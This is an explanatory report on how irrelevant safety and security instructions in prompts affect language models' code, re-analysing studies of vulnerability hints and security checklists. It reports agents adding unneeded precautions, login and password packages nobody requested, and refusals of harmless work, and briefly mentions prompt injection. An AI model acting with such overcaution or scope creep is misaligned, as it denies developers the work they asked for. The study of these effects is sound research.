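# Safety and security instructions in prompts, and how irrelevant ones degrade a language model's behaviour

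## What safety and security guidance is, and when it is irrelevant

A language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it. Companies and developers who build products on language models usually add their own instructions to the user's request. Many of these concern safety or security, such as instructions to refuse to help with weapons, check all user input, or watch for a particular kind of software flaw. *Guidance* means any safety or security instruction, warning, checklist or reminder that someone adds to a model's input alongside the task.

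Guidance that fits the task often helps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt (text that the model reads before the user's messages) improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. Problems arise when someone writes instructions once and software attaches them to thousands of tasks that the writer never saw. A rule about storing passwords may then precede a request to sort a list. Guidance is *irrelevant*, or *off-target*, when the risk or rule it names does not apply to the task. The way models generate text is one reason to doubt that they simply ignore such guidance.

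### How the input shapes the output

A model works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It processes everything in its input, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and selects one. The selected token joins the text and the calculation runs again. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, describe the process with the standard formula

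$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where X is the input and Y is a response of T tokens. If a developer adds guidance G, the input becomes X and G together, and G then stands behind the bar in every factor of the product. The model has no separate store that holds an instruction back until a suitable task turns up. Early effects can also grow. If the guidance tips the model towards importing a password library on the first line of a program, everything after that line continues a program that has a password library in it.

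Before choosing a token, a model condenses its whole input into a list of numbers at the last position, and that list alone determines the probabilities of the next token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for the standard transformer design, with random starting values and ordinary training, two different prompts produce different lists with probability one. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, which can make different prompts produce the same list. Under the proof's conditions, adding guidance to a prompt changes the list, but the text may stay the same because the probabilities can shift slightly without changing which token is most likely. Experiments are needed to determine how much the text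 changes and whether it gets better or worse.

In Yan and colleagues' method, a model first lists likely vulnerabilities and then writes code with that list in its prompt. They argue that for a pure arithmetic function, the list will be generic or empty and will not affect the coding step. An empty list would change little, but their prompt asks for five vulnerabilities whatever the task, and five generic warnings are still part of X.

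### Where guidance enters, and in what form

The system prompt is used across the widest range of tasks. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains rules on child safety, weapons, malicious code, children's medicine, eating disorders and political questions. A chat that starts with this prompt includes all of these rules, even if the user only wants help with a spreadsheet formula.

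Developers also put guidance in the user prompt, next to the task. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, appended the same security paragraph to a hundred application descriptions, including one for a page that greets a visitor by name.

Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, read a third kind of text: project rules files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the main file at the start of every session and, according to Anthropic, delivers it as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that they influence the model but don't block any actions. Developers can also make a rule load only when the agent reads files at certain paths. *Agent READMEs* (Li and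 Kashiwa, 2025) found security instructions in only 14.8% of 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) reviews a separate study of 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the categorised instructions concerned security.

Some systems search a library of guidelines and insert the ones that seem to match. This reduces the number of guidelines but does not guarantee that the remaining ones are relevant. In one run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a retrieval agent received a median of 39 security requirements per task and kept 18, which is still many for one piece of code. The chat prompt in *RESCUE* (2025) instructs the coding model to first consider whether the retrieved knowledge can be applied to the code.

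Reminders arrive during a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds, including a cyber warning and an ethics reminder, that Anthropic may send when a program called a classifier flags certain content or when some other condition is met. The long-conversation reminder comes with an instruction to follow it when it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

An instruction's position affects its authority as well as its timing. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, system instructions take precedence over the user's when the two conflict, and later system messages take precedence over earlier ones. An irrelevant safety instruction may therefore do more damage as a system-level reminder than in a user's message.

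The wording varies as much as the position, from broad policies to detailed checklists. The reminder in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities" is a broad policy that leaves the model to work out which practices matter. A checklist prescribes specific mechanisms. Andročec's paragraph calls for salted password hashing, secure session cookies and protection against forged requests, among other things. The sample checklist from OpenSSF (2025), an industry body for open-source security, is far longer and covers topics ranging from Rust and mobile storage to containers and medical privacy law. OpenSSF advises developers to extract the parts they need, because irrelevant parts make a model more likely to produce "extraneous or even incorrect code". The guide is based on expert opinion and a reading of the literature, so this warning is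 a prediction that needs testing.

Other guidance covers a single weakness. The guideline format in *MACGen* (2026) starts with the weakness's catalogue number, if one is known, then describes the problem, why it matters and how to fix it. Finally, refusal rules specify which requests the model should decline. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System prompts* forbids work on code that seems malicious, even if the user only wants it explained or made faster.

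Few of these texts include limits on when they apply. The section on medicine doses in the Opus 5 prompt is an exception. Its opening limits it to cases where the person is not a health professional asking as part of their job and explicitly says that the medicine is for a child.

### Relevance, accuracy and specificity

Guidance is relevant to a task when the risk it covers can arise in the task, or when the rule it contains applies to the task. Its relevance does not depend on whether it is correct or how detailed it is.

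Suppose a developer asks for a function that receives a file name in a web request and returns the matching invoice from a folder. An attacker could send a name such as `../../passwords.txt` to reach files outside the folder, a flaw known as path traversal. The project's rules file contains this instruction: "Resolve the full path and reject anything outside the invoices folder." For this function, the instruction is relevant and correct. If the function instead only adds up invoice amounts already in memory, there is no path to check, so the instruction is irrelevant, though still correct. For the original function, the instruction "Prevent path traversal by deleting every `../` from the file name" would be relevant but wrong, because a single pass of deletion turns `....//` into `../`, which again lets an attacker reach files outside the folder.

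How specific an instruction is is separate from both distinctions. "Write secure code" applies to the original invoice function but gives almost no help with it, while "Hash passwords with bcrypt" is quite specific but has nothing to do with invoices.

Guidance can be incorrect without being malicious. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, includes prompts deliberately written with incorrect but plausible "best practices", because developers do ask for insecure code in such terms. Errors caused by these prompts come from bad advice about a real risk, so they provide little evidence about the effects of irrelevant guidance.

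A checklist usually mixes relevant and irrelevant items, so one has to judge each item separately. Andročec's greeting page repeats whatever name the visitor types, which makes the item on safe output encoding relevant. The items on database queries and password hashing are irrelevant because the page has no database or accounts.

Experimenters need a definition of relevance that they can apply to thousands of cases, and it can differ from the everyday one. Yan and colleagues count a set of warnings as relevant if it mentions the weakness that a benchmark's designers assigned to the task, and as precise if the description also agrees with the official definition. In their example, the task is to parse an XML document and the assigned weakness is improper input validation, so a warning about excessive resource use counts as irrelevant, even though a hostile XML file can exhaust a parser's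 memory. The "irrelevant" warnings in their off-target warnings experiment therefore include some that apply to the task but don't match the benchmark's label.

### Two neighbouring problems

Irrelevant guidance doesn't apply to anything in the task, so the right answer is the same with or without it. Guidance that *conflicts* with the task is different, because the model cannot satisfy both. For example, a developer may forbid new packages while a security rule requires one for hashing passwords. Anthropic advises removing contradictions from rules files, since Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily. The distinction between irrelevant and conflicting guidance can be unclear in practice. For example, a checklist headed "mandatory" may lead a model to build a login system just so that the password rule applies.

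*Malicious instructions* differ from irrelevant guidance, which comes from someone entitled to give it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or a tool's output, and the model should not trust or obey them. Defences against injection can also make a model ignore legitimate guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message placed directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it.

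### The harms to look for

Irrelevant guidance can do harm in several ways, and each calls for its own kind of evidence. The examples below continue the invoice project.

| Harm | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A risk missed | The code hashes passwords that nobody uses and leaves the file path open | Scans or attacks aimed at the real weakness |
| An error added | A new input check rejects valid invoice names | Functional tests |
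| An unrequested feature | A login page appears | Comparison with the specification; a count of added packages |
| A changed request | The function returns a summary of the invoice in place of the file | A person or second model compares answer and request |
| A refusal | The model declines to touch financial records | Refusal rate on harmless requests |
| Wasted time or tokens | An agent searches for file paths in arithmetic code | Seconds, tokens and commands used |

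These measures can change independently. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested rules files on three Python repositories and found no detectable effect on correctness, though the study was too small to exclude effects below roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files still reduced the number of wasted full test runs, which pass/fail results alone would not have shown.

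### Measuring security and correctness

The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a public catalogue that gives each type of software weakness a number. CWE-22 is path traversal, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. In many benchmarks, each task targets one of these weaknesses. The *target vulnerability rate* is the share of generated programs that contain the targeted weakness.

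Researchers find weaknesses at scale with *static analysis*, which automatically checks source code for known patterns without running it. A scanner may wrongly flag code that is safe in its setting. Andročec gathered 7,553 findings from static tools and from tools that probed the running applications, set aside 832 as likely false positives, and confirmed none of the rest as exploitable. A scanner also misses weaknesses it has no rules for. Yan and colleagues dropped 274 of the 1,345 tasks in one benchmark because their tool, CodeQL, could not detect the weaknesses involved.

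A program can pass a security scan without working, since an empty function contains no vulnerabilities. *Functional tests* run the code on chosen inputs and check the results to see whether it works. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) therefore uses as its objective the probability that a program meets both the functional and the security requirements, so a method gains nothing by making code secure if the code no longer works.

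Functional tests also depend on assumptions about inputs. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, code written with retrieved security requirements scored 16 on a joint measure of correctness and security in one web framework, against 17 for code written without them. When the researchers used more realistic test inputs, including passwords of at least eight characters, the code written with the requirements scored 20 and the other code still scored 17. Some of the apparent errors presumably came from stricter checks rejecting unrealistic test data. The researchers chose the new inputs after seeing the results, and the three-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.25), but the example shows that a count of "added errors" can depend heavily on the tests.

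Percentages in reports of such rates also need careful reading. With self-generated warnings in the prompt, GPT-4o's target vulnerability rate on one benchmark fell from 15.0% to 2.6%, or from about 161 to about 28 vulnerable programs across the benchmark's 1,071 usable tasks. Yan and colleagues write this as a reduction of 12.4%, but it is a fall of 12.4 *percentage points*, the difference between the two rates. The *relative* reduction, which divides that difference by the starting rate, is about 83%. Relative changes look dramatic when starting rates are low. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the rate but adds one vulnerable program in every hundred.

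## Warnings about the wrong vulnerability

GPT-4o's fall from 15.0% to 2.6% was the best result in a larger experiment. Yan and colleagues had eight models warn themselves about likely vulnerabilities before writing code, and most improved much less than GPT-4o. Many of these warnings, which the researchers call *hints*, named the wrong weakness. The researchers analysed the right and wrong hints separately and concluded that irrelevant hints often increase the target vulnerability rate. But the average rate rose on only one of their three benchmarks, and one model accounts for more than half of that rise.

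### Procedure

The eight models date from 2023 and 2024. Two are closed models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other six have public weights: two sizes of CodeLlama, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, StarCoder2 15B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B.

All the tasks require Python code. SecCodePLT supplies 1,071 usable tasks covering 21 weaknesses, mostly variations on five expert-written problems per weakness. SecurityEval has only 121 tasks for 69 weaknesses, and many of those weaknesses have just one or two tasks. CyberSecEval adds 321 tasks covering eight weaknesses, with longer descriptions and more surrounding context.

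Each task went through four steps:

1. The model wrote a program from the plain task description, which gave a baseline.
2. The model read the task and listed five vulnerabilities likely to arise, each with a CWE number and a short description but no fix.
3. The model read the task together with its five hints and an instruction to write the function "while avoiding the vulnerabilities".
4. CodeQL, the static analysis tool, checked both programs for the target weakness.

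One task is to write a function that deletes an image file named in a web request, and a hint for the task warns about path traversal.

GPT-4o then classified the hints as relevant if they named the target weakness, and as precise if they also described it correctly. A task went into the relevant group if at least one of its five hints was relevant. Two people checked 80 of these classifications and agreed with GPT-4o on relevance every time. They agreed with 96% of the hints GPT-4o had labelled precise, and GPT-4o had labelled as precise 92% of the hints they considered precise.

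The experiment therefore compares lists containing no correct warnings with lists containing at least one, and has no group in which all five warnings are correct. The models differed greatly in how often they named the target vulnerability. On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o named it for 765 of the 1,071 tasks and Llama 3.2 3B for 188. On SecurityEval, GPT-4o named it for 62 of the 121 tasks and Llama 3.2 3B for 11.

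### Average results by type of hint

The table below gives the percentage-point change in target vulnerability rate when hints are added to the same tasks, averaged over the eight models. A negative number means fewer vulnerable programs with hints.

| Benchmark | Irrelevant hints | Relevant hints | Relevant and precise hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | −1.7 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| SecurityEval | +3.4 | −10.8 | −14.7 |
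| CyberSecEval | −1.0 | −1.4 | −8.6 |

Relevant hints did better than irrelevant ones on all three benchmarks, but irrelevant hints did worse than no hints only on SecurityEval. On SecCodePLT, five of the eight models got worse with irrelevant hints, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, but larger improvements in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o outweighed these declines in the average. On CyberSecEval, six of the eight models improved.

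Relevance made little difference on CyberSecEval. StarCoder2's vulnerability rate even rose from 40.5% to 48.8% on tasks with relevant hints, while it fell from 12.0% to 9.0% on tasks with irrelevant ones. The average 8.6-point fall for precise hints on this benchmark depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.2 3B. It produced only four precise hints, and its vulnerable programs on those four tasks fell from three to one. This 50-point improvement has the same weight in the average as GPT-4o's result on 170 tasks. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average fall is about 2.7 points.

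Yan and colleagues also report how many programs contain any vulnerability that CodeQL can detect, whether or not it is the target. For SecurityEval, they report an average rise of 9.4 points across all hint types, but that figure is the sum of the eight models' changes. The actual average is 1.2 points.

### The GPT-3.5 Turbo result

The largest single increase came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on SecurityEval. In the 70 tasks where its hints missed the target weakness, the number of programs containing that weakness rose from 3 (4.3%) without hints to 16 (22.9%) with them.

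This one model contributes 18.6 points to a total that the average then divides by eight. The eight changes for irrelevant hints on SecurityEval are:

$$\frac{2.9 + 6.2 - 4.4 - 0.9 + 4.4 + 3.7 + 18.6 - 3.4}{8} \approx 3.4$$

Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results are weak evidence of a general effect. The other seven models lost a net 8.5 points, or about 1.2 each on average. Four got worse, by three to five programs each, and three got better, by one to four.

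Taken alone, the GPT-3.5 Turbo result is unlikely to be due to chance. The published rates show only a net increase of 13 vulnerable programs. If 13 programs became vulnerable and none recovered, a sign test, which calculates how often coin tosses would split so unevenly, gives p = 0.0002. In the least favourable case, where all three original flaws disappeared and 16 new ones appeared, p = 0.004. But this is the most extreme of 24 results, from eight models on three benchmarks. Multiplying the p-values by 24 to correct for this gives a range of 0.006 to 0.11.

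The 70 tasks also had an unusually low rate of vulnerable code without hints. On the other 51 tasks, where GPT-3.5 Turbo did name the target vulnerability, 12 of its programs (23.5%) were vulnerable without hints and 11 (21.6%) were vulnerable with them. With hints, the model wrote vulnerable code at almost the same rate in both groups. It made poor use of its own warnings throughout this benchmark, even when they were correct.

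On SecCodePLT, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote fewer vulnerable programs with irrelevant hints, 20 instead of 38 across 446 tasks. Irrelevant warnings therefore don't consistently make the model perform worse, even though it did so on SecurityEval.

The paper also mentions only four cases in which hints introduced the target weakness, three of them with irrelevant hints. There must be others, since GPT-3.5 Turbo alone added at least 13 newly vulnerable programs on SecurityEval. The three-to-one split is therefore weak evidence of how often irrelevant hints cause new flaws.

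### Why wrong warnings sometimes helped

Even when all five hints warned about the wrong vulnerabilities, the number of vulnerable programs GPT-4o wrote on SecCodePLT fell from 54 to 25 across 306 tasks. On SecurityEval the number fell from 13 to 11 across 59 tasks, and on CyberSecEval it rose from 7 to 8 across 130. Only the SecCodePLT change is large, and it needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is the instruction that accompanies the hints. Telling a model to avoid five vulnerabilities also indicates that security matters for the task, which may lead it to write more careful code in general. The experiment has no placebo, so it cannot separate this effect from that of the hints' content. A suitable placebo would be text of similar length that either asks for secure code without naming any weakness or names weaknesses that plainly cannot occur.

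Another possible explanation is that some "irrelevant" hints were closely related to the actual vulnerability. The CWE catalogue divides broad weaknesses into narrower ones, and a warning about a neighbouring entry can call for the same fix. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, a model predicted three weaknesses for each of 119 tasks and missed the official label in 50. In 13 of those 50, it had named a direct parent or child of the right entry. For five database tasks labelled CWE-943, a general category of query injection, it predicted SQL injection, a narrower type.

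A hint can also describe a real risk other than the target vulnerability, as the warning about memory use when parsing XML does. Code written to follow such a hint may be safer in a way that the target vulnerability rate does not measure.

Conversely, a program can lose its target weakness but still have others. With hints, GPT-4o's target vulnerability rate on SecCodePLT fell by 12.4 points, but the share of its programs with any vulnerability fell only from 18.0% to 12.5%. The share with only non-target flaws, which is the difference between the two rates, rose from 3.0% to 9.9%. Some of these programs presumably had both kinds of flaw without hints and lost only the target one. Others may have gained new flaws along with extra security code, but the rates alone don't show how many programs fall into each group.

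Each model also wrote its own hints, so the irrelevant group consists of tasks whose main risk the model failed to recognise. It might have handled those tasks badly whatever extra instructions it received. Comparing each group with its own baseline removes differences in the starting rate, but not differences in how much any hint could have helped. To show that the wrong warning itself caused harm, an experimenter would have to give right and wrong warnings for the same tasks.

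CodeQL's errors add further uncertainty. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* tested CodeQL on 800 reference programs, half of them secure, and found that it classified only 50.2% correctly, about the same as chance. Those programs come from a different dataset, but similar errors could shift the count for a group of 70 tasks by several programs, especially if hints lead a model to write code in a style that CodeQL recognises more or less easily.

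### Preciseness

Naming the right weakness did not help much if the description was wrong. For the XML task, one hint correctly named improper input validation but described it as failing to check whether the user may read the document, which is an access control problem. A model that followed this description would add a permission check and leave the input unvalidated.

The published averages obscure the effect of such errors because the relevant group includes all the precise hints. Subtracting the precise group leaves only the hints with the right name and the wrong description. The table below shows the result for the number of vulnerable programs, totalled across all eight models.

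| Benchmark | Irrelevant | Relevant but imprecise | Relevant and precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 433 → 390 of 4,887 | 12 → 22 of 681 | 266 → 75 of 3,000 |
| SecurityEval | 127 → 148 of 687 | 3 → 7 of 49 | 70 → 34 of 232 |
| CyberSecEval | 173 → 156 of 1,633 | 63 → 68 of 267 | 217 → 185 of 668 |

Precise hints reduced the number of vulnerable programs by 72% on SecCodePLT, by about half on SecurityEval and by 15% on CyberSecEval. Imprecise hints about the right vulnerability increased the number on all three benchmarks, though by only 19 programs in total. In this experiment, they did harm slightly more consistently than hints about the wrong vulnerability. Yan and colleagues suggest that a vague or misleading description can make a model miss the flaw or apply the wrong fix, and these counts fit that explanation.

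The models wrote their own hints, and most of the imprecise ones came from the weaker models. On SecCodePLT, 98.6% of GPT-4o's relevant hints were precise, compared with 46.7% for CodeLlama 7B. Weaker models also tend to be worse at using hints, so the sorted results cannot fully separate the effect of poor hints from the effect of using hints poorly.

The researchers' breakdown by weakness hardly supports their further claim that precise hints work best when the fix is local, as with command injection, and less well when it involves several parts of a program, as with path traversal. With precise hints, Llama 3.1 8B left a command injection flaw in 7.1% of the relevant programs and a path traversal flaw in 3.2%. GPT-4o left neither flaw in any of them.

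### Directiveness

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave each model a single hint that always named the true target, so they could compare two wordings without interference from the models' own mistakes. One wording gave only the CWE number and official name. The other, a *directive* hint written by GPT-4o, explained how the weakness could arise in the task and what to do about it.

For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop, the bare hint is just "Loop with Unreachable Exit Condition". The directive hint explains that the loop may never end if the code doesn't update its counter or the variables that hold the sequence. The researchers checked all the directive hints for SecurityEval and a sample of 100 for SecCodePLT to make sure they added no invented requirements.

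Directive hints lowered the target vulnerability rate by an average of 4.4 points on SecCodePLT, compared with 3.7 for the bare name. On SecurityEval the reductions were 7.1 and 5.3 points. On CyberSecEval the bare name lowered the rate slightly more, by 1.6 points compared with 1.2. Naming the right weakness in the prompt mattered more than explaining it, at least for models that could already interpret the name. Neither wording had much effect on CodeLlama 7B on the first two benchmarks.

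This experiment also gives some evidence about the effect of wrong warnings. On SecurityEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3% with its own five hints. It stayed at 12.4% with one correct name and fell to 9.1% with one directive hint. The average share of programs with any vulnerability on SecurityEval rose by 1.2 points with five self-written hints and fell by 6.4 points with one correct name.

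So something about GPT-3.5 Turbo's own lists harmed it, not security warnings as such. But the lists differed from the single hint in several ways at once, since they were longer, contained wrong items, and had been written by the model itself. In practice nobody can tell a model the correct weakness for every task, and the researchers describe these results as an upper bound.

### The number of hints

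Yan and colleagues varied the number of hints from one to ten and found little change, even though longer lists usually contain more wrong hints and so might do more harm. On SecCodePLT, the target vulnerability rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.7% for GPT-4o, between 3.5% and 4.3% for StarCoder2, and between 3.6% and 4.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Ten hints occasionally did worse than a shorter list, but the rate didn't rise or fall steadily with length.

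The extra wrong hints could still have been harmful despite the flat curves. A longer list is more likely to include both the target and distractions, and the two effects could cancel out. Keeping a correct hint in the list while adding wrong ones would isolate the effect of the distractions.

Much longer lists clearly made code less secure and generation slower in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. In its method, BRACE, one model chooses likely weaknesses, and a second model receives their official descriptions and remedies. The share of secure programs peaked at three to five entries and then fell. With 100 entries it was below 40% for C++, and generation took about five times as long as with none. The researchers attribute the fall to useful entries getting lost among redundant ones. The results are consistent with the earlier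 sweep for short lists, but they show that the flat part of the curve eventually ends.

### Random warnings and newer models

The BRACE study also included a control that the test of self-written hints lacked. It replaced the chosen weaknesses with random ones from the catalogue and kept the tasks, models, number of entries and format the same. This comes close to assigning wrong warnings at random. The study tested two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models, all from 2025, on 142 tasks in each of three languages. A small classifier judged whether each program was secure.

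| Text added to the task | Average share of secure programs |
|---|---|
| No security instruction | 17.8% |
| A general request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses | 44.2% |
| Weaknesses chosen for the task | 91.2% |

The 47-point gap between chosen and random weaknesses is much stronger evidence that relevance matters than the sorted hints are, because the tasks were identical. Well-chosen weaknesses gave better results than random ones for all four models in all three languages.

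The same results suggest that irrelevant warnings don't generally make code less secure. Lists of random weaknesses did better than no security instruction in every combination of model and language. They also beat the general request in ten of the twelve, and fell short by one or two programs in the other two. Part of the benefit may come from the text around the list, which tells the model to apply the remedies and keep the program working. Some random entries will also have fit by chance. Even so, a mostly wrong list acted as a moderately useful reminder about security, much as GPT-4o's irrelevant hints did on SecCodePLT.

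The tasks limit how far this result extends. Many of them steer the model towards unsafe code, for example by asking it to copy text with a C function that never checks whether the destination is large enough. Only 17.8% of programs were secure at baseline, so almost any mention of security could help. On SecurityEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code already avoided the target weakness in 95.7% of the 70 tasks, so a warning could fix few programs but make many worse. The classifier also agreed with human labels on only 83.8% of a sample of generated Python programs.

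In August 2026, the researchers tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same benchmark. With no security instruction, 21.8% of the models' programs were secure. A general request for security raised this to 84.3%, and warnings about relevant weaknesses raised it to 95.4%, so newer models need much less help from a specific hint. The researchers did not warn these models about random weaknesses. The test therefore replicates the benefit of relevant warnings on 2026 models but does not measure the effect of irrelevant ones.

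In ordinary use, warnings usually fall somewhere between random and well chosen. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, using five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model first assigned a task to broad categories such as "database management" or "cryptography". A list of weaknesses for those categories was then added to the prompt, along with instructions to reason step by step. The prompt for a task that involved a database could therefore include warnings about many database problems the task did not have.

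Across 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python, the plain prompt led to 202 vulnerabilities and the prompt with the lists to 258, with increases in all four languages. The step-by-step prompt without the lists is a better comparison because it otherwise used the same template, and it led to 228. Adding the lists to that prompt made the code about 8% longer, so vulnerabilities per thousand lines rose only from 1.67 to 1.75. Kharma and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between prompting methods in the number or density of vulnerabilities. Broad lists did not make the code safer, and the evidence that they made it less safe is weak.

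Yan and colleagues did not run functional tests in their prevention experiments, so their results would not show any loss of functional correctness. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) added a general security instruction to ordinary programming problems from LiveCodeBench, for which the whole instruction was irrelevant. The share of correct solutions fell by 4.1 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by 6.2 for its stronger o3.

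## Security checklists that change what is built

Unlike the warnings tested so far, which named flaws to avoid, security checklists often name mechanisms to build, such as password hashing or session cookies. A coding agent creating a whole application can comply by adding features. Andročec had two agents build the same web applications with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, the applications had about a third fewer security findings but depended on roughly twice as many packages.

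### The 400 applications

Andročec wrote 100 specifications, ranging from single-purpose utilities to platforms with user roles and workflows. Of these, 46 required Node.js, 39 Python and 15 PHP. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.5, each built an application from every specification twice, once per prompt. The first prompt contained the functional requirements and asked for a runnable application. The second was the same except that it added the security paragraph.

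Andročec ran the same scanners on all of the generated code without editing it. Static tools checked the source code and the list of packages, and dynamic tools tested the 392 applications that responded over the web.

Specification S001, the page that greets a visitor by name, shows how poorly a fixed paragraph can fit a task. It calls for a single name form, built with Python and the Flask framework, and no database. Apart from a general demand to follow the OWASP Top 10, an industry list of common web risks, the paragraph contains these requirements:

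| Requirement | Does it apply to the greeting page? |
|---|---|
| Validate input and encode output | Yes. The page displays text from the visitor, which could contain a script |
| Set security headers | Yes. Every web response has headers |
| Hide internal errors | Yes. Any web application can fail |
| Use parameterised database queries | No. There is no database |
| Hash passwords | No. There are no accounts |
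| Limit users to their own resources | No. There are no users or stored resources |
| Protect state-changing requests against forgery | No. Submitting a name changes nothing on the server |
| Secure the session cookies | Only if the agent adds sessions |
| Read secrets from the environment | Only if the agent adds something that needs a secret |

Following one irrelevant requirement can make others relevant. Suppose the agent decides to protect the name form against forged requests. A common Flask library for doing this keeps a token in the visitor's session, which Flask signs with a secret key. The agent now has to secure a session cookie and keep the key out of the source code. These steps all follow the security paragraph, even though a page that greets a visitor doesn't need them.

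### Fewer security findings

| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity dependency advisories | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |
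| Median generation time, Claude Code | 180 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Median generation time, Codex CLI | 129 seconds | 168 seconds |

Applications built with the paragraph had 35% fewer findings on average after Andročec adjusted for agent, complexity and programming language (rate ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.71). High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half.

Most of the overall reduction was in findings about missing security headers, cookie settings and defaults that reveal too much. Headers and error messages matter for almost any web application, including the greeting page, so much of the benefit came from requirements that did apply. The irrelevant requirements did not cancel that benefit. Findings fell by 37% in the single-purpose utilities, where the fewest requirements applied, and by 26% in the most complex platforms, although the intervals overlap.

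These results come from scanners, which may score visible settings more highly than real security. Andročec's smaller, earlier pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), makes it less likely that the benefit is only an artefact of scanning. Claude Code built six applications with and without a similar security section, and Andročec reviewed every finding by hand, confirming 51 without the section and 24 with it. All 13 critical or high-severity findings were in the applications built without it. One of these applications signed its login tokens with a secret written in the source code, so an attacker could take over any account.

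The pilot's applications had logins, file uploads and administrator pages, chosen to test these risks, so the pilot's security section suited them far better than the later paragraph suited S001. Claude Code also built each version only once, so chance could have affected the results.

Security instructions do not always help this much. In *Broken by Default* (2026), adding explicit security instructions to the system prompt lowered five models' average vulnerability rate on 50 coding prompts only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed. Andročec explains similarly weak results in earlier studies of code snippets by arguing that a security paragraph works mainly when an agent is choosing an application's defaults, and a single function has few defaults to choose.

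### Packages for features nobody requested

A *direct dependency* is an outside package that an application lists in its manifest file. In 171 of the 200 pairs, the application built with the security paragraph gained at least one. Some of these packages were useful, since an application with accounts needs a way to hash passwords.

The clearest evidence about requirements that don't fit the application comes from 20 Node.js specifications that mention no users, accounts, roles or sessions. The two agents produced 38 comparable pairs of applications from these specifications. With the paragraph, 36 of the 38 applications (95%) declared a login or session package, compared with 17 (45%) without it. Andročec concludes that the agents treated the required mechanisms as features to implement.

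The 36 applications did not necessarily all have a login page, because the category includes session packages, which an agent might add only to support protection against forged requests. But the agents added the password-hashing package bcrypt in 58 pairs, and at most 52 Node.js pairs come from specifications that mention users. At least six pairs therefore gained a password library even though their specifications don't mention users.

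The 45% figure shows that agents often add such packages even when the prompt does not mention security. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader form of this tendency in eight models working on existing repositories. In each task, a fact in the repository or the request showed that some precaution was unnecessary, for example because an automated system already ran the full test suite. Without extra guidance, the agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 58.7% with Claude Opus 5.

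Tests would have missed most of the unnecessary precautions, since 92.7% of the runs that contained them still completed the task. But developers rated these runs 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale than other successful runs, and would have accepted 38% of them unchanged, compared with 78% of the others.

Andročec checked that the applications built and started, which 386 of the 400 did, but did not otherwise test whether they worked. The results therefore do not show whether the extra machinery broke any requested features.

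### Why advisories rose but not per package

An *advisory* is a published notice that a version of a package has a known vulnerability. High-severity advisories rose by 146 while high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by 49, so the total rose from 301 to 398. All of these advisories come from Node.js applications, because the Python scanner did not report severity and the PHP applications had no dependency scan. The pilot had found no vulnerable dependencies, and Andročec revised the pilot's conclusion after the larger experiment.

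To find out whether the added packages were unusually bad, Andročec compared the 86 pairs of Node.js applications that had a manifest in both versions. The average number of direct dependencies rose from 4.49 to 9.87, and the average number of high-severity advisories from 2.19 to 3.93. The number of advisories per dependency was therefore

$$\frac{2.19}{4.49} \approx 0.49 \quad \text{without the paragraph, and} \quad \frac{3.93}{9.87} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{with it.}$$

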